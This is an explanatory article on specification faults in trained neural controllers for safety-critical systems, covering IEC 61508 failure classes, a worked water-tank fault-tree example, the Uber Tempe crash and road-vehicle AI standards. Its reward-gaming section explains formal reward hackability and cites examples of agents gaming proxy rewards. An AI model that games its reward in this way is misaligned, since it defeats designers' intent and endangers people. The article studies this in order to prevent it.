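# Modelling systematic specification faults in learned controllers for safety-critical systems

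## Random failures, systematic faults and learned controllers

A learned controller is a control function, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards rather than from rules or equations written by an engineer. Developers normally freeze a learned controller before it enters service, so the same input always produces the same output. Researchers have proposed such controllers for nuclear reactors, chemical plants, aircraft and cars. These systems are safety-critical because a malfunction can kill people or seriously damage property or the environment.

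A learned controller can fail because its hardware breaks, or because its designers specified the wrong behaviour, even when every part works. If the training reward leaves out a condition that matters, a network can earn a perfect score, pass every test that engineers derive from the same requirements, and still cause an accident when that condition occurs. Every copy of the network will fail in the same way, so running three copies gives no more protection against this fault than running one. Safety engineers distinguished hardware failures from specification faults long before anyone trained a network as a controller.

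### Two kinds of failure

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the basic functional safety standard, IEC 61508, for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018) adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles.

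IEC 61508 classifies every failure of a safety system as either a random hardware failure or a systematic failure. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes both definitions in full. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from degradation, such as corroded contacts, cracked insulation or dried-out capacitors. Ladkin glosses it as "your kit breaks", and warns that statisticians mean something else by "random". A systematic failure follows deterministically from some cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation will remove that cause. Repair does not help, since replacing the faulty unit with an identical one reintroduces the cause. Recreating the cause also reproduces the failure. The first example cause the standard lists is human error in the safety requirements specification.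 Because the standard allows random failures only in hardware, every software failure counts as systematic, including any failure of a trained network.

Failures from wear can be described statistically. Nobody can predict when a given relay will fail, but a large population of relays fails at a steady, measurable rate. If that rate is λ per hour, the chance that one relay fails within t hours is 1 − exp(−λt). At one failure per million hours, that is just under 0.9% a year. Some parts wear out more from use than from age, so IADC's *Random Failure*, an entry in the drilling industry's lexicon, allows a probability per demand (an occasion on which the safety function has to act) as well as a rate over time.

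Systematic failures leave no such record to extrapolate from. According to a note to the IEC definition, no one can quantify them accurately because the events that lead to them are hard to predict (reliability theorists have long disputed whether this holds for software). So the standards address them through requirements on how people work. Rajaram (2020), writing for the chipmaker Texas Instruments, describes the same division under IEC 61508 and ISO 26262: manufacturers manage systematic failures through a rigorous development process, meet numerical targets for random failures, and leave systematic failures out of the numerical calculation.

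The steps in that process are fairly uniform across industries. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) sets out the usual order: analyse the hazards, assess the risks, devise mitigations, write the safety requirements, design to them, verify and validate, and keep monitoring the system in service. Verification checks that a component meets its specification, while validation checks that it is fit for its purpose. Validation is harder, but only validation can expose a wrong specification.

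The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. According to the overview in IEC (2022), SIL 1 requires reducing the frequency of the accident by a factor of 10 to 100, SIL 2 by 100 to 1,000, SIL 3 by 1,000 to 10,000 and SIL 4 by 10,000 to 100,000. Higher levels also place stricter demands on development. These demands are the reason the levels exist. Designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, but they had to consider systematic failures as their systems grew more complex.

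Some evidence supports the concern about specifications. IEC cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical and petroleum plant and machinery. The investigators traced 44% of them primarily to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, 6% to installation and commissioning, and the rest to operation, maintenance and later changes. Specification is the largest group by a wide margin, although the percentages are rough because the sample is small (44% is 15 incidents), and incidents that attract an investigation are not a random sample.

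### How a controller is learned

Developers train most learned controllers in one of two ways. In supervised learning, as the National Academies describe it, developers collect examples that pair an input with the right output, and an algorithm adjusts the network until its outputs come close to the right ones. For a controller, the inputs are states of the plant and the outputs are the actions an expert took in those states. The expert may be a human operator or a slower program that needs more computation. Engineers call this imitation learning or behaviour cloning. Training reduces the average distance between the network's action and the expert's action as far as it can, over the states in the data set.

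Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The network acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each step. By trial and error, the algorithm finds a policy, a mapping from observed states to actions, that makes the expected sum of rewards large. Because the developers score results instead of specifying the right actions, training will favour any behaviour that scores highly, whether or not they intended it.

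Whether a controller is conventional or learned, people have to convey their intent, meaning what they need it to do in the world, through statements that developers can work from. Each statement is a specification, and a learned controller has more of them than a conventional one. Written requirements come first, as in any project. The reward function or the expert's recorded actions then restate the requirements in a form an optimiser can use, and this step can omit a condition that everyone took for granted. The simulator is also a specification, though people seldom call it one, because the controller is never trained on physics that the simulator leaves out. Acceptance tests come last, each with a test oracle, the rule or measurement by which engineers judge a run right or wrong. If the oracle rests on the same mistaken assumption as the reward, engineers will judge the resulting faulty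 behaviour to be correct.

The National Academies treat the training data as the specification of a learned component. Nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs, so on this view the specification is always incomplete, and safety depends on the network behaving sensibly between the examples. This fits poorly with standards that expect engineers to work down from requirements to code. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the British engineering institution IET, finds a gap between the methods used to produce such algorithms and those that conventional safety standards recommend, and concludes that developers will need other kinds of safety argument to close it.

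### How near such controllers are to safety-critical plant

Learned controllers for nuclear reactors are attracting interest, but much work remains. Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, trained networks to imitate an expert controller for a pressurized water reactor that has to follow the grid's changing demand. The expert is a program that solves a new optimisation problem at every step, subject to a strict limit on how far the core's power distribution may drift from its reference. The training set held about 80,000 points from 260 simulated 48-hour runs, with 100 more runs added later.

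On 1,000 test runs, the two variants of their own design came within 1% of the expert's control signal on average. When the variants acted alone, 2.2% and 4.7% of runs were infeasible under the safety limit. The variant that copied the expert more closely had the higher rate, although the difference in closeness was small compared with the spread between runs. Training had optimised closeness to the expert, but safety depended on staying within the limit. When the network only supplied a first guess to the expert's optimiser, both variants stayed feasible in every run and the computation took about 15% less time. All these results come from a simulator of a single plant.

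In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model (360 million parameters) to write out control-rod movements for a requested change in reactor power. The share of runs that ended within 1% of the target rose from 6% to 92% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 100,000 synthetic scenarios. The task is a single manoeuvre simulated under normal conditions, without sensor faults, and Lee and colleagues propose the model only as one component behind other layers of protection. They also have reservations about using reinforcement learning for this purpose, because it needs extensive interaction with the plant or a simulator, it is sensitive to the details of the reward, and its path to a licence is unclear.

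Chemical plants may be closer to using learned controllers. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, recalls an example from a US nuclear regulator's 2024 conference in which a machine-learning agent controlled a tank's level when a classic feedback controller could not, and worked perfectly once trained. Bye thinks such a controller could be acceptable even in a nuclear setting if engineers limit its inputs and outputs, test it for its intended use, and keep a conventional safety system behind it. He does not think the safety system itself, the loop that shuts the plant down, is ready for AI methods. The weak point in this scheme is that the tests cover the intended use as the testers understand it, so the conventional safety system has to catch failures caused by anything they misunderstood.

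The rules for such software are also unfinished. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the coming third edition of IEC 61508, sorts AI software into three technology classes. The standard would apply directly to class I, but to class II only with extra requirements from a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope mentions only the hardware that runs class III software. Voting on the first part is due to close on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely publication date.

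### The tank

The following example and its numbers are invented. The example puts a learned controller in the safety role that Bye considers premature, because the effect of a wrong specification is easiest to see there.

A water tank overflows at 8.2 m. Three channels (redundant paths that each perform the same safety function) decide by majority vote when to stop filling it. All three run the same trained network, which its developers rewarded for keeping the indicated level at or below 8.0 m. The operators want full tanks, so the network lets the level rise to that limit before it stops the filling.

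No instrument in the tank measures the level directly. A gauge at the bottom measures pressure, which equals density times gravity times depth, and the electronics calculate depth by dividing the pressure by gravity and by 1,000 kg/m³, the density of cold water. When the water is cold, a reading of 8.0 m is correct and leaves 20 cm to the rim. Water near its boiling point has a density of about 958 kg/m³, so a reading of 8.0 m corresponds to a depth of 8.0 × 1000/958, or 8.35 m, which is above the rim. In an open tank, the water reaches the rim when the gauge shows 7.86 m, so the reading can rise no further and the electronics never send the signal to stop.

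One demand in 2,000 is a hot fill. Separately, each channel fails at random once in 1,000 demands, independently of the other two, and then does not call for a stop. On a hot fill, the floor floods even though nothing has broken and the network keeps the indicated level below 8.0 m, as its reward required.

### Fault trees and the probability of failure on demand

A fault tree is a diagram that works backwards from an accident. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top, here "the tank overflows on a demand", and traces its possible causes, then the possible causes of those, down to basic events simple enough to be assigned probabilities. Logical gates join each event to its causes. The tree shows which combinations of basic events are enough to cause the accident, and the analyst can use the probabilities of the basic events to compute the probability of the top event.

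An AND gate passes a failure upwards only if all its inputs occur. If the inputs are independent, their probabilities multiply, so two particular channels of the tank, each failing randomly once in 1,000 demands, both fail once in a million demands. An OR gate passes a failure upwards if any input occurs. For independent inputs, its exact probability is one minus the product of the chances that each does not occur, but for rare events adding the input probabilities gives a very close approximation. Any two failed channels can outvote the third, and three channels form three pairs, so the random part of the tree comes to about three in a million. Multiplying is accurate only to the extent that the failures are independent, so analysts commonly correct for shared causes with a beta factor, the fraction of a channel's failure probability that comes from causes it shares with the others.

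The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the safety function fails when a demand arrives. It depends on the controller and equally on the demand profile, the probability distribution of demands in real use. Call the set of demands on which the controller acts wrongly its failure region F, write Q(F) for the chance that a demand drawn from the profile lands there, and let r be the chance of a random failure of the whole voting system. Then

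pfd = Q(F) + (1 − Q(F)) × r.

For the tank, F is the set of hot fills, Q(F) is 1/2,000 (0.0005), and r is 0.000003. The pfd is about 0.000503, and random failures contribute well under 1% of it. In the fault tree, the hot fill is a single event under the top OR gate, with no AND gate above it to reduce its contribution. The same network would have a pfd of 0.000003 in a plant that takes in only cold water, and about 0.05 in a plant where one fill in 20 is hot.

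When demands are infrequent, the risk reduction factor is the reciprocal of the pfd. Counting only random failures therefore gives the three channels a factor of about 330,000, above the SIL 4 band. Including the hot fills in the tree reduces the factor to about 2,000.

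## What counts as a specification fault

A specification fault is a difference between the specification and the intent that can lead to harm even when the controller meets the specification. For example, hot fills account for nearly all of the tank's failure probability, even though the network never breaks the limit in its reward. IEC 61508 puts failures from specification faults in the same systematic class as those from coding errors and poor training, but the three causes need different repairs.

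### From intent to behaviour

Engineers write down the intent for a controller as requirements, then turn those into a reward or training target. They use this to train a policy, which then determines how the controller behaves in the plant. They may also restate the requirements as formal properties, which are precise enough for a computer to check. Mistakes can enter at every step.

The tank's operators need the water to stay inside and the rest of the plant to keep working. Suppose their engineers write, "The water level shall not exceed 8.0 m." This requirement is correct but incomplete. The tank feeds a pump that would break if it sucked in air, but no requirement sets a minimum level, so a controller that never filled the tank would comply.

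The formal property is "at every moment, the gauge reads 8.0 m or less". This step introduces the hot-fill fault because the property constrains the gauge reading instead of the water itself, as the requirement did, and the gauge reads low when the water is hot. The floor would still flood even with a valid proof that the network satisfies the property.

A correct property can still be translated into a faulty reward, because the reward only penalises an outcome that the property forbids. Suppose the reward gives one point for each litre delivered and subtracts 500 points whenever the water passes 8.0 m. A fill that passes the limit to deliver 600 extra litres scores 100 points more than one that stays within it, so training will favour the overshoot.

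Even with a correct reward, the network may not learn the intended behaviour in training. For example, if the simulator rarely produced very slow fills, the network may stop them too late. After training, an installer at the plant may connect a gauge that reports centimetres to a network that expects metres.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, divide the chain more coarsely. Their "ideal specification" is what the designer wants, the "design specification" is the objective the designer gives the system, and the "revealed specification" is what the system does in use. An analyst can see that something is wrong by comparing the revealed specification with the ideal one, but needs the steps in between to find out where, because a bad objective and bad training can produce the same flood.

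### Telling it apart from other faults

The main test for a specification fault is to imagine replacing the trained network with a policy that meets the specification perfectly and runs on sound hardware. If that policy could still cause the harm in the same situation, the specification is at fault.

A specification is faulty if a controller could meet it and still be unsafe, even if some of the policies it allows are safe. For example, a controller that stopped every fill at a reading of 7 m would meet the tank's specification and never cause a flood. The specification is still faulty because the network that fills to 8.0 m also meets it.

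The table gives a question for each kind of fault. A yes points to that kind, and one accident can earn several.

| Kind of fault | In the tank | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Specification fault | Hot water overflows while the gauge reads less than 8.0 m | Could a policy that met the specification perfectly still cause this harm? |
| Learning fault | The network stops slow fills of cold water too late | Does the trained network break a specification that is correct for this situation? |
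| Implementation bug | The plant computer sends centimetres instead of metres | Does the network act correctly on the developers' machine and wrongly on the plant's? |
| Input outside the operating domain | A contractor fills the tank with light oil | Did the stated conditions of use rightly exclude this situation? |
| Attack | An intruder alters the gauge signal | Did the harm depend on someone intending it? |
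| Random hardware failure | A relay sticks and the inlet valve stays open | Would an identical unit in good repair have acted correctly? |

The operating domain causes the most argument. Suppose the tank's manual says "cold water only". The supplier can then say that a hot fill is outside the domain and deny any fault. But if the operators need hot fills, the manual contradicts the intent, and the specification fault is in the stated domain. A correct boundary must also be enforced, for example by an interlock that blocks hot water. The 2024 paper *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that any adequate definition of safety has to cover that enforcement.

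Attacks can also overlap with specification faults. If the owners needed the controller to withstand tampering but nobody wrote that requirement down, an intruder who tampers with it is exploiting the omission.

### Omissions, assumptions and conflicts

An omitted requirement passes the main test easily, since no policy can violate a requirement that nobody wrote. But after any accident, someone can claim in hindsight that the intent ruled it out, and if that is enough, almost every accident becomes a specification fault. A fairer check is whether the people responsible would have agreed that the behaviour was wrong if they had been shown the situation beforehand. The tank's operators would have agreed at once about the dry pump. In other cases, the people responsible would have had no answer, because nobody yet knew what the right behaviour was. *Risk Management Core* (2023), which proposes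 a way to specify the behaviour of automated vehicles, names this missing knowledge as one cause of inadequate specifications.

A wrong assumption can make a carefully argued requirement fail. Write S for "the gauge reads 8.0 m or less", E for "the water has a density of 1,000 kg/m³" and I for "the water is at most 8.0 m deep". The engineers reason correctly that S and E together imply I. When the water is hot, however, E is false, so S can hold while I fails. The assumption therefore has to count as part of the specification. Engineers can repair the fault by changing S so that the electronics correct for temperature, or by letting in only cold water so that E is true.

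The main test can miss faults caused by conflicting requirements. Suppose a second rule forbids the controller to stop a fill while the fire pumps are running. During a fire, water may flow in faster than the pumps take it out, and then no policy can obey both rules. The specification passes the test because there is no complying policy that could cause harm. The test should therefore also count a specification as faulty if no policy can meet it in a situation that can occur and the conflict can lead to harm. A learned controller will still act in that situation, and its action will depend on the relative size of two penalties, which a developer may have chosen for other reasons.

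### Reward gaming

A reward can be wrong even when the requirement behind it is correct. Training then raises the score while the outcome people wanted gets worse, which researchers call reward gaming or reward hacking. Rudner and Toner's examples include a boat in a racing video game that looped endlessly around a harbour collecting points instead of finishing the race. They worry more about errors that do not show up in tests than about cases like this, which developers usually notice before deployment. The tank belongs in the more worrying group because every test fill with cold water would pass.

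Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected total under the proxy, the reward that developers actually use. Later rewards may count for less than earlier ones. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

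J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, the proxy prefers one policy and the true reward prefers the other.

The tank's rewards meet this definition. Suppose both give one point for each metre on the gauge at the end of a fill. The proxy subtracts 10,000 points if the reading passes 8.0 m, while the true reward subtracts 10,000 if water goes over the rim. A policy that stops filling at a reading of 7.6 m scores 7.6 under both, because even hot water is then only 7.93 m deep. A policy that stops at 8.0 m scores about 8.0 under the proxy. Under the true reward, it loses 10,000 points on one fill in 2,000, which lowers its average score by 5 points to about 3.0. Training on the proxy will therefore favour the policy that sometimes overflows the tank. Hackability is a relation between two reward functions, so it does not require the network to search for a loophole.

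Small omissions from a reward are sometimes harmless. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it never scores a worse result above a better one. If it rewards only the attic, it becomes hackable, because it scores a clean attic alone above a clean bedroom and kitchen.

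Their main result is that this kind of safety is very rare. If the set contains every policy, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, a pair of rewards is unhackable only in the uninteresting cases where one reward scores all policies equally or both rank all policies in the same order. This is because a policy's expected total reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. When two linear functions slope in different directions, one can always rise while the other falls, and an unrestricted set of policies allows changes that have this effect. If developers restrict the set to finitely many policies, useful unhackable pairs always exist.

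The theorem shows that a bad pair of policies exists, but training may never find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative for this reason. They also cite a 2022 experimental study by Pan and colleagues, in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. Since nearly every practical reward is hackable in the formal sense, hackability alone cannot define a specification fault. The difference must also be able to cause harm. Because no particular score counts as a pass, "meeting" a reward has to mean scoring as highly as possible.

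### When the reward is right

In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the reward is correct, but the policy has learned a rule that matches it only during training.

Suppose the tank's developers correct their reward so that it penalises the true depth, and give the network a thermometer. In the simulator, hot water always arrives through a narrow pipe, so hot fills are slow. The network learns to stop early whenever the flow is slow, without using the temperature, and scores perfectly. Later the plant installs a wider hot-water pipe, and the tank overflows the first time it fills quickly with hot water.

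A policy that met the corrected reward on that fill would have stopped in time, so by the main test this is a learning fault. But someone also decided which fills the simulator would produce. If the plan for the training data left out fast hot fills, and the operators needed the controller to handle them, the plan contains a specification fault as well. Either way, the first repair is to add fast hot fills to the training runs. If the plan was faulty, the acceptance tests also need checking, because it may have left the same gap there.

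### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car controlled by Uber's own driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat at the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The case concerns a whole driving system rather than one trained network, but the same chain from intent to behaviour applies.

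The software sorted each object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of its class. For instance, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no assigned goal either, although the software could predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the software predicted its path without using its past positions.

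According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds it repeatedly switched her class between vehicle, other and bicycle. After each switch it had no tracking history for her, so it predicted that she would stay where she was or, once the class had held for a moment, move along the neighbouring lane. It placed her fully in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to steer around her.

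The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in emergencies to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. After that, the design allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph. The driving system had reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

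Uber's software had no way to assign a pedestrian the goal of jaywalking. This was an omitted requirement that could have been identified without hindsight, because people in the company knew about the hazard. Operators had reported occasionally meeting pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, and their training prepared them for it. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The rule about past positions was also part of the design, and it depended on the wrong assumption that an object's class would stay stable long enough to predict a path.

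The misclassification, by contrast, is a failure to meet the specification, because the design already called for the software to recognise pedestrians and it never recognised this one. It is also a learning fault to the extent that training produced the classifier. The *Vehicle Automation Report* puts more weight on the design, attributing even the failure to classify her to the missing crosswalk. The final report separates the design problem from the misclassification. Its account fits the described mechanism better, because a steady classification as a pedestrian could have led to a correct prediction.

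The braking rules came from a conflict between avoiding false alarms and avoiding collisions. Uber resolved it by relying on the operator to watch the road, but she was streaming a video on her phone. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the two sets of radar might interfere. None of these factors belongs to the specification of the prediction software, so the specification faults contributed to the death but do not fully explain it.

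Uber later changed the software to consider that pedestrians might cross anywhere, to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, and to brake without the one-second delay. It also let the system brake when that would only make a crash less severe. When Uber replayed the sensor data through the new software, the system classified the woman correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber ran this simulation itself. The new version also contained other changes, so the result does not show which repair mattered most.

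### How the road-vehicle standards divide the ground

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers the risk of harm from vehicles that have not malfunctioned. This risk comes from "functional insufficiencies", which are either insufficiencies of specification or performance insufficiencies, meaning limits on what the equipment can do. An insufficiency produces dangerous behaviour only under a triggering condition, which in the tank example is hot water.

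*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing such hazards, gives an inadequately specified braking level as an example of an insufficiency of specification, and an obstacle detector that misses too many obstacles as an example of a performance insufficiency. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) adds road signs missing from the specification and a radar with too short a range. An insufficiency of specification is close to a specification fault as defined here. Performance insufficiencies are broader than learning faults because they include limits of sensors, brakes and computers that training could not remove.

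*The Safety Shell* (2023) cites an earlier study of disengagements, occasions when an automated driving system stops driving. That study attributed 14% of the disengagements it investigated to faults and 69% to functional insufficiencies. The 69% figure suggests that most disengagements happen without anything breaking, but it does not give the share due to specifications, because functional insufficiency is a broader category.

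ISO 21448 separates insufficiencies from the faults in ISO 26262, on the grounds that they need different countermeasures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that engineers then have to keep two sets of analyses consistent. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm show how the two standards can treat the same hazard differently. In their example, the software for a hands-free motorway driving feature mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway and offers the feature there. ISO 26262 gives this hazard the lowest rating, which carries no special safety requirements, but ISO 21448 calls for an assessment of the remaining risk because someone could be hurt and the driver might not regain control.

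*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds the definitions in ISO 21448 circular, because the standard explains hazardous behaviour in terms of insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and defines both in terms of hazardous behaviour. *Risk Management Core* notes that the standard has general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for insufficiencies of specification. Defining a specification fault by its distance from the intent avoids the circularity but requires establishing what the intent was.

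ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI components. Its scope covers three sources of risk: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. It also proposes a causal model for tracing an insufficiency to its root. In an example from the certification company UL, an incomplete specification leaves a kind of animal out of the training data, and the car later fails to detect such an animal on the road. The root cause is an insufficiency of specification. The omission of fast hot fills from the tank's simulator would also count as one. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

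### Can a component without a full specification be faulty?

One objection to all of these definitions is that if no statement of the right behaviour exists, no behaviour can depart from it, and the word "fault" has no meaning. Developers train a network to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels are a pedestrian. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK nuclear regulator, finds that current AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour. Adelard says this makes hazard analysis very difficult and limits what testing can achieve.

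This objection applies more strongly to learning faults than to specification faults, because a learning fault requires a correct specification to depart from, while a specification fault requires only an intent that the specification fails to capture. But the definition becomes less useful as the specification shrinks. With no specification, every policy complies and every harm passes the main test, so the test no longer helps identify what to repair.

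The usual reply is that engineers can specify the hazards even when they cannot specify the task. Abbaspour and colleagues work through an example for the software that decides whether a car is on a permitted road. They derive measurable requirements from the hazard of driving on the wrong road, without trying to define what every permitted road looks like. The software must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time in normal conditions, with at most one false classification in ten hours. It must calculate a confidence score at least five times a second, and if the score falls below 0.80, the system must alert the driver and begin slowing the car within a tenth of a second.

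They offer these numbers only as a proof of concept. If each of the five scores a second counts as a classification, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors in ten hours, so the accuracy requirement adds nothing to the limit of one error. The confidence rule also works only if the score drops when the software is wrong. Software that gave a wrong answer with a high score would meet the rule and stay on the wrong road.

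Even so, the reply gives "fault" a meaning. "No water over the rim" completely states a hazard without describing a good fill. The tank's engineers could have stated that hazard correctly and still made a mistake when they converted the rim's height into a gauge reading.

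## What it means to give a systematic fault a probability

Using the figure of 1 in 2,000 for the tank means treating a specification fault as a chance event. Some safety engineers consider this a mistake because the tank's network never changes or wears out. In their view, it has no probability of failing, just as a wrong sum in a textbook has no probability of being wrong.

### The argument that a frozen controller cannot fail by chance

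The argument has four steps:

1. A frozen controller gives the same output whenever it receives the same input.
2. Nothing in it wears out, so this will still be true in ten years.
3. Its response to any given input is therefore permanently right or permanently wrong.
4. So the controller is either correct or incorrect, and it has no probability of failure.

Engineers disagree about step 1 when the controller is a neural network. A European working group on aviation standards for AI describes AI systems in its charter (EUROCAE, *WG-114*) as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for three aerospace companies, say in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a network's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. They are right about a frozen network, because chance affects training but plays no part after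 the developers fix the weights. Step 1 fails for a network that keeps learning in service, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will at first approve only networks that have stopped learning.

Step 2 is sound. A decaying memory cell can corrupt a weight, but that is a random hardware failure.

Step 3 is true only if "input" means the whole situation. The tank's network receives only the gauge reading. If the gauge shows 7.86 m and the water is cold, the rim is still 34 cm away and the network is right to keep filling. If the water is near boiling, the same reading means that the tank is full. The network gives the same output in both cases, but that output is wrong when the water is near boiling. Whether an output is correct therefore depends on the demand, which includes the state of the plant as well as the reading.

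Step 4 does not follow even with that repair, because a controller can be always right on some demands and always wrong on others. The tank's network is right on 1,999 fills in 2,000.

### Where the chance comes from

Write w(x) = 1 if the controller acts wrongly on demand x, and w(x) = 0 if it acts correctly. Because the controller is deterministic, w(x) never takes a value in between. If Q(x) is the chance that the next demand is x, the chance that the controller gets the next demand wrong is

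Σ Q(x) w(x) = Q(F),

the term for the failure region in the formula for the pfd.

The tank's network stops at a reading of 8.0 m and the rim is at 8.2 m, so the tank overflows when the water's density is below 1,000 × 8.0/8.2, or about 976 kg/m³. Water becomes that light at about 74 °C. The failure region is every fill hotter than that, and the sum is

(1,999/2,000) × 0 + (1/2,000) × 1 = 0.0005.

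The network supplies the 0 and the 1, and the plant supplies the fractions.

Schäbe's *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* describes systematic failures in much the same way. It deals mainly with hardware, but one of its examples is a software error. Nothing ages in this example, but the system still fails at a random time because the outside influence that activates the error arrives at a random time. The failure is deterministic only in the sense that engineers can point to one definite cause.

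Nobody can quote a failure rate for the network alone, because the rate also depends on how often the plant fills its tank and on the share of fills that are hot. A plant that fills its tank ten times a day makes 3,650 demands a year and should expect about 1.8 overflows. With the same share of hot fills, a plant that fills once a week should expect one overflow in about 38 years.

The hot fills can be given a probability even if they are not random. A cleaning crew might send hot water to the tank twice a year, on dates fixed in advance, so that anyone with the schedule knows when the floor will flood. Random hardware failures are similar, since someone who could follow every crack in a relay's insulation could predict when it would fail. Schäbe explains that engineers use probability because too many influences act on a failure for anyone to describe them all. An analyst who has the cleaning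 schedule should use it, and will then find a pfd close to 1 on two fills a year and close to 0 on the rest.

The calculation does not work in some conditions. Schäbe distinguishes influences that change a probability distribution, such as a heavier load on a mechanical part, from influences that leave no usable distribution, such as a hacker. A new customer for hot water would change the tank's demand profile, and the analyst could recalculate. But an intruder who knew about the gauge could send hot water at will, so the record of past fills would not help predict the next one.

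### Three probabilities that people confuse

"There is a small chance that this controller is unsafe" can mean several things. Reliability analysts call a probability aleatory if it describes chance in the world, and epistemic if it describes someone's lack of knowledge.

| Probability | In the tank | Kind | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance over demands | The next fill is hot | Aleatory | A change in what the plant pumps; records of past fills improve the estimate |
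| Chance over products of the same development process | A team with the same brief produces a network that overflows | Aleatory before training, epistemic once a particular network exists | Training again with new seeds and data; giving the brief to other teams |
| Belief that a fault exists | An assessor who has never thought of hot water suspects that some such fault remains | Epistemic | A better hazard analysis; a test that measures the water itself; an accident at a similar plant |

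There is usually epistemic uncertainty about the chance over demands. An analyst who has counted 3 hot fills in 6,000 has some evidence for a share of 1 in 2,000, but the true share could easily be half or double that. Counting more fills reduces this uncertainty but doesn't change how often hot fills occur.

For ordinary software, the chance over products is mostly a thought experiment, because no company writes the same program a hundred times. A network's developers can come closer to doing so by retraining it with a fresh sample of data or a different random seed, the number that determines such things as the starting weights. Suppose the tank's developers train 100 networks this way. Some may stop slow fills too late while others stop them in time, and the spread would show how much the learning depended on luck. But every network that learned its task well would overflow on a hot fill,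 because retraining doesn't change the specification, and the developers gave all 100 the same reward. To sample specification faults, the company would need new teams to write the requirements afresh, and those teams might all trust the gauge too.

Data from past projects can partly substitute for repeating a project. *LWRS Efforts on Qualitative and Quantitative Risk Assessment of Digital Software Systems* (Chen, Bao and Shorthill, 2024) uses defect reports from five open-source programs, including three databases and a car's driving software, to estimate the effects of each kind of defect. When the researchers sorted reports by hand, they estimated a 62% chance that a timing defect would make an action come early, late or out of order. The estimate was 76% when a program sorted 3,526 reports. Both figures are probabilities given that the defect exists. They also come from reported defects,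 so they provide little information about omissions that nobody has noticed.

The probability that a systematic fault exists is a degree of belief, which is a different kind of quantity from a failure rate. Suppose an assessor gives a 10% chance to a fault that would make the tank overflow once in 2,000 fills. A thousand fills in real use without an overflow should lower that belief to about 6%. A thousand test fills with cold water should leave it at 10%, because the tank would pass them whether or not the fault existed. Multiplying 10% by 1 in 2,000 gives 1 in 20,000, which is the assessor's probability of an overflow on the next fill. It is not the tank's overflow rate, which is 1 in 2,000 if the fault exists and zero if it doesn't.

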